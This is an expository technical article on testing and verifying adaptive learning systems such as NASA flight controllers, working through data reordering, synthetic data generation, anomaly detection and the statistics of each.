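# Verifying an adaptive system on future inputs by reordering data, generating data and detecting anomalies

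## Why a system that keeps learning is hard to verify, and three ways to try

An adaptive system changes its internal rules or numerical weights in response to the data it receives while in use. A phone keyboard that adjusts its word suggestions to its owner is a harmless example, and a flight controller that re-estimates how a damaged aircraft handles is a far more demanding one. Verifying a system means gathering evidence that it meets its stated requirements, and most of that evidence comes from tests before release. Adaptation can make this evidence out of date, because after some months in service the software may follow different rules from the ones it followed when it passed the tests.

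Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, named three ways to explore data that an adaptive system has not yet received. An engineer can replay the recorded data in many random orders, generate artificial data from known probability distributions, or attach an anomaly detector, a rule that flags inputs or outputs unlike earlier ones. Other authors call it a novelty detector or an out-of-distribution detector.

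### Why a passed test can expire

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines an adaptive system as one that "changes behavior based on an active feedback process" when the system or its environment changes. The study attributes the difficulty of verifying such systems to the assumption in safety assurance that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before the system operates. A system that rewrites part of itself while operating may violate that assumption.

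In an adaptive system, the learner rewrites the program. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a learner as a function that takes in data and returns a program. Let h be the input history, the ordered sequence of data the learner has received so far. The learner L turns h into a model f = L(h), which answers the next input x with f(x). An ordinary test fixes h and varies x, so correct answers give the tester some evidence about L(h) but no direct evidence about L(h′), where h′ is the longer history the learner will have received a week later. The tests therefore have to cover histories as well as single inputs.

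In an invented example, an engine alarm must sound at any temperature reading of 70 or more. Its designer makes it adaptive, so that it sounds when a reading exceeds the average of the previous five by more than 10. After five readings of 50, the limit is 60, so a reading of 70 sets off the alarm and the test succeeds. If the engine instead warms slowly from there through 58, 60, 62, 64 and 66, none of these readings sets off the alarm, but the average rises to 62 and the limit to 72. A reading of 70 then no longer sets off the alarm, although the code has not changed. The order of the readings also matters, because the limit would have ended at 60 again if the warm readings had come first and the five 50s last.

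There are far too many possible histories to test them all. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues worked with simulator data from a NASA flight controller. (V&V stands for verification and validation; validation means checking whether the requirements were right to begin with.) About ten seconds of flight gave them 200 frames of data, each made up of seven numbers. Even if a frame could take only two values, ten seconds would allow 2^200 histories, or about 1.6 × 10^60. The researchers concluded that analysing every safety issue of such a system beforehand is practically impossible.

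An old test keeps some value if learning can change the model only a little at a time. Participants in a December 2000 NASA workshop suggested limiting how fast the weights of a neural network can change (Pecheur, Visser and Simmons, 2001, *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems*). A neural network is a model built from many simple connected units, and its weights set the strength of the connections. A mathematical proof that learning can never take the model outside a safe region would give stronger assurance, if someone can find one.

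Some histories are much more likely than others, and an engineer who can try only a few needs a way to describe which ones are likely. A distribution describes how often each value, or combination of values, occurs. Distribution shift is a change between the data a system learned from or passed its tests on and the data it receives in use. For example, the shift is large when a controller trained on an intact wing has to fly a damaged one. Van Wesel and Goodloe point out that most learning algorithms assume that data items do not influence one another and all come from one distribution. They regard this assumption as always false to some degree, because data in use rarely match the training data.

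Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Data are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in every order. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. The readings from the warming engine are not exchangeable, because their order carries information.

### When the learning happens

The difficulty depends on when the system learns. Most of the large language models on sale in 2025 and 2026 stop learning before release. The developer trains the network, fixes its weights and sells access to the result. A user's conversation affects later answers in that conversation but doesn't change the weights. Such a system is still hard to test, but developers can at least test the same model that users get. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) write in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* that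 once the weights of a network in flight software stop changing, engineers can compute the expected output within an acceptable margin of error and check the network against it. A fixed model can still fail when distribution shift changes its inputs, even though the software stays the same.

Periodic retraining sits in between. A common example is a bank that refits its fraud filter every month on recent card payments. Each version stays fixed long enough to be tested, but the results are valid only until the next version replaces it, or until the payments change, if that happens sooner. *Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Amazon, argues that checks made at deployment lose their validity over time because data evolve. Some or all of the tests then have to be run again, which the paper proposes calling "progression testing". Somebody also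 has to decide when to retrain and how old a record can be before it is no longer relevant.

A system that learns during use has no such pause. Examples are the phone keyboard and the controller in NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, a research project of the early 2000s. The controller's first version combined a fixed network with one that kept learning. The fixed network learned the aircraft's handling characteristics from wind-tunnel data before flight. A separate algorithm estimated the actual characteristics from measurements in the air, and the second network learned the difference between the two during flight. Only the second network is adaptive in the sense above. Mackall and colleagues confined their guidance mostly to the fixed network and left the verification of networks that learn in operation to research then under way. The participants in the December 2000 workshop had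 also agreed that systems that learn in operation are much harder to verify than fixed ones.

### The frozen flap and the list of three

Menzies and Pecheur introduce their list with the learning curve, a graph of how accurate a learner's model is after a given number of examples. To draw such curves, they use a sequence study, in which they repeatedly shuffle a data set, train on growing portions of it and test on the rest. They then consider a controller that must cope with a sudden change to an aircraft, such as left-wing flaps frozen in place. The analyst must predict the shape of the curve for inputs that have not yet arrived in order to answer the question "would the controller adapt fast enough to save the plane?"

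The speed of learning matters as well as the accuracy. Suppose data arrive at 20 frames a second, as in the simulator runs above, and each frame counts as one example. A learner whose curve levels off after 100 examples then controls the aircraft poorly for five seconds, while one that needs 2,000 examples does so for a hundred seconds. The slower learner could lose the aircraft even if it would end up equally accurate.

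It also assumes a requirement with a deadline, and the field had not agreed on one. Pecheur and colleagues write that a system adapting to a hardware failure might be unstable or unsafe for a short time, and that workshop participants could not say whether this was acceptable. One idea was to require the system to return to a safe state within T seconds, but nobody proposed a value for T. Pecheur and colleagues admit that the requirements for such systems were poorly understood.

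Section 6.2 ends with a paragraph that lists three of the "many ways" to explore possible future inputs. The first is the sequence study, which randomises the order of the existing data many times and has the learner learn from each resampled ordering. This can show how much a learning curve depends on which examples happened to come early. Because the sequence study uses only past data, it can't test how the learner responds to a frozen flap if the record doesn't contain one. The result also depends on the data being exchangeable. If the flap froze halfway through the recording, shuffling scatters the frozen readings among the normal ones and removes the sudden change that the controller had to handle.

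Synthetic data are inputs generated from a model of the world, either a stated probability distribution or a simulator, instead of taken from a recording. The survey by Menzies and Pecheur says the distribution can come from current data or from knowledge of the environment. Fitting it to current data produces new combinations of familiar values, but these tend to have the same gaps as the record. Knowledge of the environment, such as the aerodynamics of a jammed flap, can supply inputs beyond the record if that knowledge is right. The survey also describes the operational profile, a model of how often each kind of input will occur in use. A tester can sample from the profile to get typical inputs, or invert it to get rare ones. Menzies and Pecheur add that an accurate profile is very difficult to build for a deep-space mission, the kind of mission for which NASA most wanted autonomous software.

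The last method is an anomaly detector, which triggers when new data differ from data the learner has handled before. It needs past data to establish what is familiar, but it checks live data.

Menzies and Pecheur (2005) do not rank the strategies, estimate the resources each would need or work out which failures each would miss. They spend the next subsection on detectors but only one sentence on synthetic data for learners. Their survey is a chapter in volume 65 of *Advances in Computers*.

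The list dates from a short period when NASA was trying to fly learning software. The Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to let a pilot keep control of an aircraft and land it after a major failure or combat damage. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) lists procedures for verifying "non-deterministic neural net software" among the project's objectives. Pecheur had helped organise the workshop of December 2000, where the options for systems that learn in use were to verify them continually, to prove that they stay within safe bounds, or to certify a whole class of networks at once. West Virginia University, a partner in the flight project, developed anomaly detectors for the controller, and Menzies co-wrote several of the papers. By September 2003 NASA had completed a series of evaluation flights on a modified F-15B (NASA, 2003). The theory was less advanced.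 In *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) still held that traditional testing and proof could not certify such systems, because both rely on assumptions that don't hold for them.

### Before use and during use

Replaying old data and generating new data both yield predictions, though possibly wrong ones, before anyone relies on the system. If most of the learning curves from a thousand simulated flap failures level off too late, the engineers can still change the learner or keep the aircraft on the ground.

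An anomaly detector works mostly after the system is released. Menzies and Pecheur describe one detector that checks the learner's inputs and can reject strange ones, and another that checks its outputs and can stop strange ones from reaching the rest of the system. Some repair action must follow, which in an aircraft might mean handing control to the pilot or, in a critical situation, ejecting. They compare this arrangement to having a verification analyst permanently assigned to the system. Such a detector may well fire when the flap freezes, but it can't estimate, either then or before the flight, how long the controller will take to recover. Engineers can run a detector on simulated failures to find out which ones it flags, but any foresight then comes from the simulator.

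A detector is also limited because it measures how unfamiliar an input is, while the operator wants to know whether the system's answer is correct. Van Wesel and Goodloe observe that for classifiers there is usually no true answer available at run time to compare with. The detector therefore uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for error. It can raise a false alarm on an input the system would have handled correctly, or miss a familiar-looking input that the system gets wrong.

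It is hard to define which inputs are familiar to an adaptive system. Van Wesel and Goodloe consider checking whether an input occurred in the training data, but judge the method ill-suited to systems that keep learning, because their training data are not well defined. If the detector's boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs stays fixed after release, it may keep flagging the frozen flap long after the controller has learned to handle it. If engineers let the boundary move with the data, the false alarms may stop, but the detector then becomes an adaptive system too, and its earlier tests stop being valid, just as the controller's do.

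## What can be calculated about each strategy

### One learner and three failures

When a learner has only one weight, we can calculate by hand what reordering, generation and detection would each find. Suppose the weight w starts at 0, and after each reading x the learner adds 0.2(x − w) to it, moving w a fifth of the way towards x. The system is unsafe whenever w exceeds 3.5. The recorded data has 20 readings, which are all 0 except at steps 5 and 16, where the reading is 10. The first 10 raises w to 2. By step 15 w has fallen to about 0.2, so the second 10 raises it only to about 2.2, and the recorded run is safe.

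Shuffling the record sometimes puts the two 10s side by side. The weight then rises to 2 and then to 3.6, which is unsafe. A single 0 between them limits the peak to 3.28. Two 10s can occupy 20 positions in 190 ways, and they are adjacent in 19 of those, so one order in ten is unsafe. The chance that none of 30 random shuffles puts the 10s side by side is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

Suppose the engineers also know, perhaps from the sensor's specification, that each reading has a 0.001 probability of being 20, independently of the others. One such reading takes w from 0 to 4. A generator fitted only to the record would never produce a 20, but one that uses this probability produces at least one in about 2% of 20-step runs. The engineers need about 150 runs, or 3,000 readings, for a 95% chance of getting one. If the generator also produces 10s at the recorded rate of one in ten, about one run in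 six contains two adjacent 10s, so generation also exposes the ordering failure.

Suppose the sensor starts to drift, which neither the record nor the generator covers. The readings climb by 0.5 a step, starting at 0.5. The weight lags behind them and passes the limit at step 11, when the reading is 5.5 and w is about 3.67. A detector that flags any reading more than 1 away from every recorded value fires at step 3, on the reading of 1.5, which leaves eight steps to act. The same detector would fire on a reading of 20, but only at the step where w jumps to 4, so an alarm alone would come too late. The detector would have to check each reading before it reaches the learner and block the anomalous ones, like the pre-filter that Menzies and Pecheur describe. It doesn't fire on two adjacent 10s, because 10 is a recorded value.

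### How many shuffles

Let p be the fraction of orders that lead to a failure. One random shuffle misses them with probability 1 − p, and N independent shuffles all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. Reducing that probability to 0.05 takes N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) shuffles, which is close to 3/p for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3. The total number of orders does not appear in the formula. Twenty different readings have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, but if a tenth of those lead to a failure, 30 shuffles have at least a 95% chance of including one.

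Menzies and Pecheur plot learning curves from 20 shuffles of each data set. Twenty shuffles have a 95% chance of including a bad order only if at least 14% of orders are bad. Their sequence study also reports the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy, but one bad run among twenty may barely change either. A tester looking for failures should therefore also keep the worst curve.

The fraction p becomes very small when a failure requires particular frames to appear in a row. Liu and colleagues got 200 frames from about ten seconds of simulated flight. In a record of that length, with every frame different, a controller that fails only when one particular frame comes straight after another particular frame will fail on 1 order in 200, and 600 shuffles are enough. If the failure requires a particular run of three frames, the fraction is 1 in 39,800 and the tester needs about 120,000 shuffles.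 A run of four would require about 24 million.

How p relates to future readings depends on whether they are exchangeable with the past ones. If they are, every order of the recorded values was equally likely, and the next 20 readings have the same joint distribution as the recorded 20. The share of bad shuffles is then an unbiased estimate of the probability that a fresh learner would fail on the next 20 readings. But the estimate comes from a single record and takes no account of values missing from it. Exchangeability does limit the chance that the 21st reading exceeds all 20 before it to 1 in 21, because each of the 21 was equally likely to be the largest. That is still nearly 5%, which is a large risk to leave unaddressed in an aircraft.

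If the readings aren't exchangeable, the estimate can be wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose the engineers record the first eleven readings of the drifting sensor and shuffle them. The learner gives the most weight to the latest readings, so w climbs highest when the readings arrive in increasing order, as they did from the sensor. Every other order gives a lower peak, so shuffling can only make the drift look safer than it was.

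### Random orders and the worst order

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much forgetting can differ between random and worst-case task orders in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks in sequence. The model is linear with d weights, and each task is a data set that many settings of the weights fit exactly. The learner starts from the weights that the previous task left, fits the current task perfectly, and then loses access to its data. The analysis assumes that at least one setting, w*, fits all the tasks. Fitting a task moves the weights to the nearest setting that solves it, so their distance from w* never grows. Forgetting is the average squared error on the tasks already seen, on a scale where the maximum is 1.

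Evron and colleagues choose both the tasks and their order, and the learner sees each task once. Forgetting after k tasks is then within a term of order 1/√k of its maximum, so for large k the learner forgets almost everything. Their construction makes consecutive tasks very similar, so each one moves the weights only slightly towards w*. It also places most of the tasks near the first, almost at right angles to the last. A slowly changing environment may also produce similar consecutive tasks, but it need not share the construction's other properties.

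Random orders have much better guarantees. If the learner draws each task at random, with repeats allowed, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where r is the average number of independent examples in a task. This bound can take many tasks to become useful. With 1,000 weights and r = 10, it falls below 1 only after about 8,900 tasks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removes the dependence on d with a bound that shrinks as 1/k^(1/4). It also proves that random order alone, without repeating any task, prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a tighter result by Attia and colleagues, which limits the expected loss to 13/√k with or without repeats. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression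 via Increasing Regularization* (2025) states that no algorithm can guarantee a rate faster than 1/k when tasks arrive in random order with repeats.

If the average loss across orders is small, few orders can have a large loss. For a record of a million tasks, the bound on the average, 13/√k, is 0.013, so at most 2.6% of the orders can end with a loss above 0.5. A tester would need at least about 115 shuffles for a 95% chance of meeting one of them, and this minimum grows with the square root of the number of tasks. If the tasks arrive in one of those orders in service, the system will fail, even though a large replay experiment may never have tested that order.

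Shuffling can also mislead when data arrive in a regular cycle, like the days of the week. Evron and colleagues constructed 128 tasks for a model with two weights and presented them either in a fixed cycle or in random order. By their formulas, forgetting after k presentations is at least about 251/k for the cycle, once k exceeds 128². For random orders, it is at most 9/k on average. An engineer who shuffled such cyclic data would underestimate forgetting by a factor of about 28 or more.

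Searching for the worst order by hand is also unreliable. Tsipory and colleagues studied greedy orders, which always present the remaining task that the model gets most wrong, or the one that would move its weights furthest. In experiments with random regression data and with image classification, greedy orders led to faster learning than random ones. But the researchers also constructed collections of tasks, in any number of dimensions d of 30 or more, on which a single greedy pass leaves a loss of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d), however many tasks the learner has fitted. They demonstrated this with 999 tasks in 1,000 dimensions. Whether an order is harmful depends on the data, so a tester who tries only a greedy order may see better results than the system will get in use.

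These theorems apply only loosely to a flight controller. They concern errors on old tasks, while the pilot needs correct behaviour in the next few seconds. Tsipory and colleagues note that placing similar tasks one after another can improve accuracy during learning, although placing dissimilar tasks together is generally better for accuracy across all tasks. The analysis also requires one setting of the weights to fit every task. A frozen flap can break that requirement because the same command now moves the aircraft differently, so the controller should forget some of what it learned. Evron and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that their assumption excludes cases where forgetting helps.

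### What clean simulated runs prove

If engineers generate n independent runs and none fails, they can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure in a run, q, is at most about 3/n. This is because the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)^n, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n. For example, 3,000 runs without a failure give a limit of about 0.1%. For 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n, so reaching the same 0.1% takes about 4,600 runs.

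The runs have to be independent, so each one starts with a fresh learner. Three thousand runs of 20 steps therefore can't reveal a fault that appears only after the weight has risen slowly for 10,000 steps, whereas one run of 60,000 steps could.

*Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) uses guarantees of the same form, known as "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples, the program's error rate is at most ε under the distribution the samples came from. The paper distinguishes the error rate over all inputs from the error rate over a subset of them. A pedestrian detector can have a low error rate over all images because most contain no pedestrian, yet miss many of the people who do appear. A guarantee restricted to images with people is stricter, but it needs enough such images.

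If a flap freezes in one run out of 1,000, an adaptive controller could lose the aircraft every time that happens and still have an overall failure rate of only 0.1%. Generating 3,000 runs that all include a frozen flap is more informative. If the controller never loses the aircraft in those runs, the 0.1% limit applies to the failure rate when a flap is frozen.

These limits hold for the generator's distribution, which may differ from the world's. A standard measure of the gap is the total variation distance d (no longer the number of weights), which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. A run ending in failure is one such event, so its probability in the world can exceed its probability under the generator by at most d. The limit therefore becomes 3/n + d, and more runs reduce only the first term.

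The distance must be between distributions of whole runs rather than single readings. Suppose the world produces 0s, except for a 20 with probability 0.001 at each step, and the generator never produces a 20. The two distributions differ by only 0.001 for a single reading, but over a run of 20 steps the distance is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 0.02. A million generated runs without a failure would then give a limit of 0.000003 + 0.02 on the probability of failure. The 0.02 is warranted because the learner would fail in every run that contains a 20, which is about 2% of real runs.

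The number of real runs limits how small engineers can show d to be from data alone. If an event occurs in none of m recorded runs, its true probability may still be as high as 3/m, and a generator that omits the event will agree with all the recorded data. Justifying a small d this way therefore takes a great many real runs, which synthetic data was meant to avoid. Knowledge of physics can take the place of those runs if somebody can defend it.

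### One failure in a billion hours

The strictest requirements need far larger samples than these. A common target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion (10^9) hours of operation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this target is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that rate gives about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the target is met would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

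Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by working from single inputs. If each input causes a failure with constant probability p, and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). In their example, a system receives ten inputs a second and may fail with probability 10^−9 in a ten-hour flight, so p can be no higher than 2.78 × 10^−15. The mean time to failure is then about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, for one copy on test. With ten thousand copies, the expected wait for one failure would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

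Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the test results. An observer who starts with no useful belief about the failure rate, and then sees t0 hours without a failure, should give a probability of t0/(t0 + t) to surviving another t hours. A 95% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight therefore requires 190 failure-free hours. The odds of surviving another t0 hours are even, so even odds of lasting a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours first. Prior knowledge could reduce the testing, but it would have to supply nearly all of the confidence. In one of their examples, where the required median life is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer must more or less believe before the test that the system meets the requirement.

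Neither calculation accounts for learning, which changes an adaptive system's failure probability over time. Butler and Finelli remark that when a system's failure probability changes over time, a tester would have to put the system into a random state for each moment of interest and then feed it random inputs, which takes even more testing.

For an adaptive system that corrects itself from its own errors, the closest classical parallel may be a reliability growth model, which predicts the reliability of a program that programmers repair after every failure. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating the trend, they calculated that the last fault that had to be removed for each program to meet the aviation target would take between 45,000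 and 680,000 years to cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns at much more modest levels of reliability. For a command and control system, the test time needed to reach a given mean time to failure rose from 22 times that mean after 40 failures to 70 times after 130. Large faults show up early, and each remaining one takes longer to find and contributes less to the failure rate. An adaptive system probably faces the same slowdown, and it can also unlearn things that worked.

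Simulation weakens the part of the argument about testing time. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulated flight 1,000 times faster than real time, they would complete 3 billion hours of flight in 300 hours. Butler and Finelli accepted that accelerated tests can work for very slow systems, but doubted that such tests could work for real-time systems, which tend to use all of a computer's capacity. Computing power has grown enormously since then. But the d in 3/n + d remains, and to support the aviation target the simulator would have to match the world to within one part in a billion for each hour of flight. The obstacle is then justifying the claim that the simulator is that accurate.

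Most systems have more modest targets. If a system is allowed to fail once in a thousand uses, a few thousand runs without a failure are good evidence that it meets its target. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest level, but another part of the standard warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

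### Why no detector catches everything

Suppose an engineer splits the range of readings into 100 intervals that are equally likely in normal use, and a detector flags five of them. The detector then raises an alarm on 5% of normal readings. Suppose a fault makes every reading fall into a single interval, which could be any of the 100. Averaged over the 100 possibilities, the detector catches 5% of the faults, the same as its alarm rate in normal use, whichever five intervals it flags.

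Detectors work in practice because engineers have some idea of which faults are likely. A broken temperature sensor, for example, may tend to give extreme values. Detectors do better than chance only because of such assumptions, and each assumption leaves gaps. In the worked example, a detector that checks readings one at a time would not flag a stream of only 10s, because 10 is a familiar reading. But the stream as a whole is very different from the record, and it makes the learner unsafe at the second step.

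The total variation distance also limits detection. For any detector that judges one input at a time, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most the distance between the distributions of normal and shifted inputs. The same limit applies to whole runs. If the distance between generated and real runs is 0.02 and the detector raises false alarms on 1% of generated runs, it can flag at most 3% of real runs. An error of 0.02 is too large to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 runs, but engineers would need many runs to notice it.

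Learning theorists have studied whether a detector can be learned from examples. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several impossibility theorems, then identifies practical situations where the theorems' conditions don't hold and learning is possible. Perfect detection is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, because the same input can come from either source. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection is not always learnable even when the two never overlap. Intuitively, a finite record doesn't show where the familiar region ends. After twenty readings of 0 and 10, a reading of 5 might be a fault or a normal value that had not come up yet. The same paper shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability.

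An engineer can close a particular gap by having the detector examine several readings together. A detector that examines pairs will flag two adjacent 10s, because that pair never occurs in the record. Longer windows catch more patterns but cause more alarms. If 10s arrive independently at a rate of one in ten, about 1% of pairs are unlike any in the record. The figure rises to 8% for windows of five readings and 26% for windows of ten, and many of those windows are harmless to the learner. Longer windows also require a longer record to establish what is normal.

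### Betting against exchangeability

A tester can check, as data arrive, whether they are exchangeable, using a method that Vladimir Vovk and his co-workers based on exchangeability martingales. A martingale is like a gambler's capital in a fair game, where the expected capital after the next bet always equals the present capital.

The tester starts with a capital of 1. When a reading arrives, the tester calculates u, the share of all readings so far that are at least as large as the new one, with a random adjustment for ties. If the readings are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever its earlier values were. The tester can bet that high readings will keep coming, for example by multiplying the capital by 1.5 if u is at most 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. If the readings are exchangeable, these factors average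 1 and the bet is fair, so steady growth of the capital is evidence that the readings are not exchangeable.

A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm. In a fair game that starts with a capital of 1 and allows no debts, the probability of ever reaching a capital of C is at most 1/C. A tester who raises the alarm at a capital of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs. By contrast, an ordinary detector with a 1% false alarm rate on each reading would produce about 720 false alarms an hour at 20 readings a second.

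Limiting false alarms delays detection. Suppose the tester begins to bet after the 20 recorded readings and the sensor then starts to drift. Only the two recorded 10s are larger than the new readings, so u stays below 0.15 and every bet wins. The capital passes 20, the threshold for a 5% false alarm limit, at the eighth step of the drift. It passes 100, the threshold for a 1% limit, at the twelfth. The learner becomes unsafe at the eleventh step, so the first alarm comes in time and the second comes one step too late. The simple distance detector fired at step 3, but it has no guarantee about false alarms.

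Two adjacent 10s raise the martingale's capital to only 2.25, which is appropriate because exchangeable data sometimes contain such pairs. Shuffling finds the failure that such a pair causes. The martingale tests the assumption of exchangeability behind the shuffles, so once it raises an alarm, the engineers should stop relying on the old shuffles as a forecast.

Even if the test raises no alarm, the data may not be exchangeable, because the test responds only to departures that the bet can exploit. For example, a stream that alternates strictly between 10 and 0 has a completely predictable order, and it raises w above 3.5 at the third 10. But the bet described above wins on most of the 10s and loses on most of the 0s, and the capital shrinks by about a quarter with each pair. A tester who suspected alternation could design a bet that detects it quickly.

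### When the learner affects its own inputs

The calculations so far assume that the learner does not affect the readings it receives, but in a control system it often does. For example, an aircraft's next speed and attitude depend on the controller's latest commands, which depend on what the controller has learned.

Suppose we change the example so that each reading is an outside disturbance plus 1.5 times the current w. The engineers recorded the disturbances with the learner disconnected and got a 10 followed by 0s. When they replay this record, w rises to 2 and then decays to about 0.5 over the next six steps. With the learner connected, w also rises to 2, but the next reading is 3 instead of 0, so w goes up to 2.2. It then grows by 10% at every step and passes 3.5 at step 7, so a single 10, which was harmless in every shuffle, now causes a failure.

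Reordering the record can't reveal this, because the recorded readings stay the same however w changes. Recording with an earlier version of the learner connected wouldn't help, since those readings would reflect that version's weights. A fixed file of synthetic inputs has the same problem.

A simulator can include the loop if it computes each reading from the learner's latest output, but it must also use the right feedback strength. At each step without a disturbance, w is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2b, where b is the feedback factor, so disturbances die away if b is between 0 and 1 and grow if it is larger. Suppose the simulator uses 0.9 and the true value is 1.5. After a disturbance of 10, w decays slowly in the simulator, but in the world it grows until the system is unsafe. If disturbances of 10 arrive at a rate of one in ten, the total variation distance between simulated and real runs of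 20 steps is about 0.86, which makes the limit of 3/n + d useless. The distance also depends on the learner, because changing the learning rate sends the system into different states, where the simulator may be more or less accurate.

A live detector does receive the readings that the loop produces. In this example, the distance detector fires at step 2, on the reading of 3, five steps before w passes the limit. If it withholds that reading from the learner, w stays at 2 and the next reading is 3 again, so the system remains safe but the learner stops learning.

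## Experiments that replay recorded data in new orders

Menzies and Pecheur describe the sequence study as an M-by-N procedure, where M is the number of shuffles and N the number of parts in each. It has five steps:

1. Shuffle the examples.
2. Split the shuffled data into N equal parts.
3. Train the learner on the first part and test it on all the others. Then train a new model on the first two parts and test it on the rest, and so on, until only one part remains for testing.
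4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until M shuffles are complete.
5. Report the mean and standard deviation of the M accuracies at each training size.

With M = N = 20, the learner trains 380 times, because each of the 20 shuffles has 19 training sizes.

### Repeated cross-validation and its statistics

A related procedure, 10-way cross-validation, is a standard way to estimate a model's accuracy on new examples. The tester again cuts the data into ten parts, but trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. A 10-by-10 study does this for ten shuffles of the data and produces 100 results. Each model trains on 90% of the data, so the study measures the finished model's accuracy but not how quickly accuracy improves with more data. Menzies and Pecheur use 10-by-10 studies to compare learners.

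The 100 results all come from one data set. Any two training sets from the same shuffle share eight of their nine parts, and training sets from different shuffles share 90% of their examples on average. Every example also appears in ten of the 100 test sets. A few unusual examples can therefore shift many of the results in the same direction.

Testers usually use a t-test to decide whether one learner is really better than another. The test divides the mean difference by its standard error. It assumes that the results are independent, and its degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of results, so 100 independent results would give 99. Menzies and Pecheur use 10 instead, relying on work by Bouckaert. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Bouckaert argued that dependence between the experiments makes the theoretical degrees of freedom wrong,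 and that testers should use a value found by experiment.

In an invented example, one learner beats another by 1 percentage point on average, and the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the differences were independent, the standard error would be 0.5 points and the t statistic (the average difference divided by its standard error) would be 2.0, just over the 1.98 needed for significance at the 5% level. With ten degrees of freedom, which correspond to 11 independent results, the standard error rises to about 1.5 points, the t statistic falls to 0.66 and the threshold rises to 2.23, so the advantage may well be due to chance. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, object that most tests ignore the variation from the choice of training set. Their corrected test adds the ratio of test to training examples, here 1/9, to the 1/100 in the variance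 formula, which reduces the t statistic to 0.57.

More shuffles don't solve the problem, because the uncorrected standard error shrinks with every repetition even though the data stay the same. With enough repetitions, almost any difference could look significant. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* compared five tests and warns against ever using a t-test on several random splits, because it too often reports a difference where none exists. A sequence study needs similar caution, since its standard deviation measures variation across orderings of one record, and a second record could give quite different curves.

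### Six learning curves

Menzies and Pecheur ran a 20-by-20 study of one decision-tree learner on six data sets. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of questions about its attributes. They concluded that two of the data sets were too small. On contact-lenses, which provided no more than about 16 training examples, accuracy varied too much between shuffles for stable predictions. On primary-tumor, mean accuracy was still rising when the training data ran out, but it was below 40%.

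On soybean and audiology, accuracy climbed steeply and levelled off before the data ran out, so the amount of data was adequate. On credit-a and breast-cancer, the learner reached medium to high accuracy very early and then stopped improving, which Menzies and Pecheur took to mean that these data sets were larger than necessary. Accuracy never reached 100% on any data set. They regard this as normal, because a model that fits past examples perfectly may have learned trivial details that will cause errors later.

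The levelling-off point shows how fast the system learns, and the spread between shuffles shows how consistently it learns. The mean curve can be misleading. If half the runs jump from 50% to 90% accuracy after 50 examples and the other half after 250, the mean is 70% in between, an accuracy that no run had. For a requirement with a deadline, counting the individual curves that meet it is better. If 17 of 20 do, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all orders that would meet it is about 62% to 97%.

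Part of the spread comes from the test sets. If a study splits 500 examples into 20 parts, the last step leaves only 25 for testing. The measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time would vary by about 8 percentage points from one test set to the next, even if every shuffle produced the same model. A separate test set of fixed size would remove this effect.

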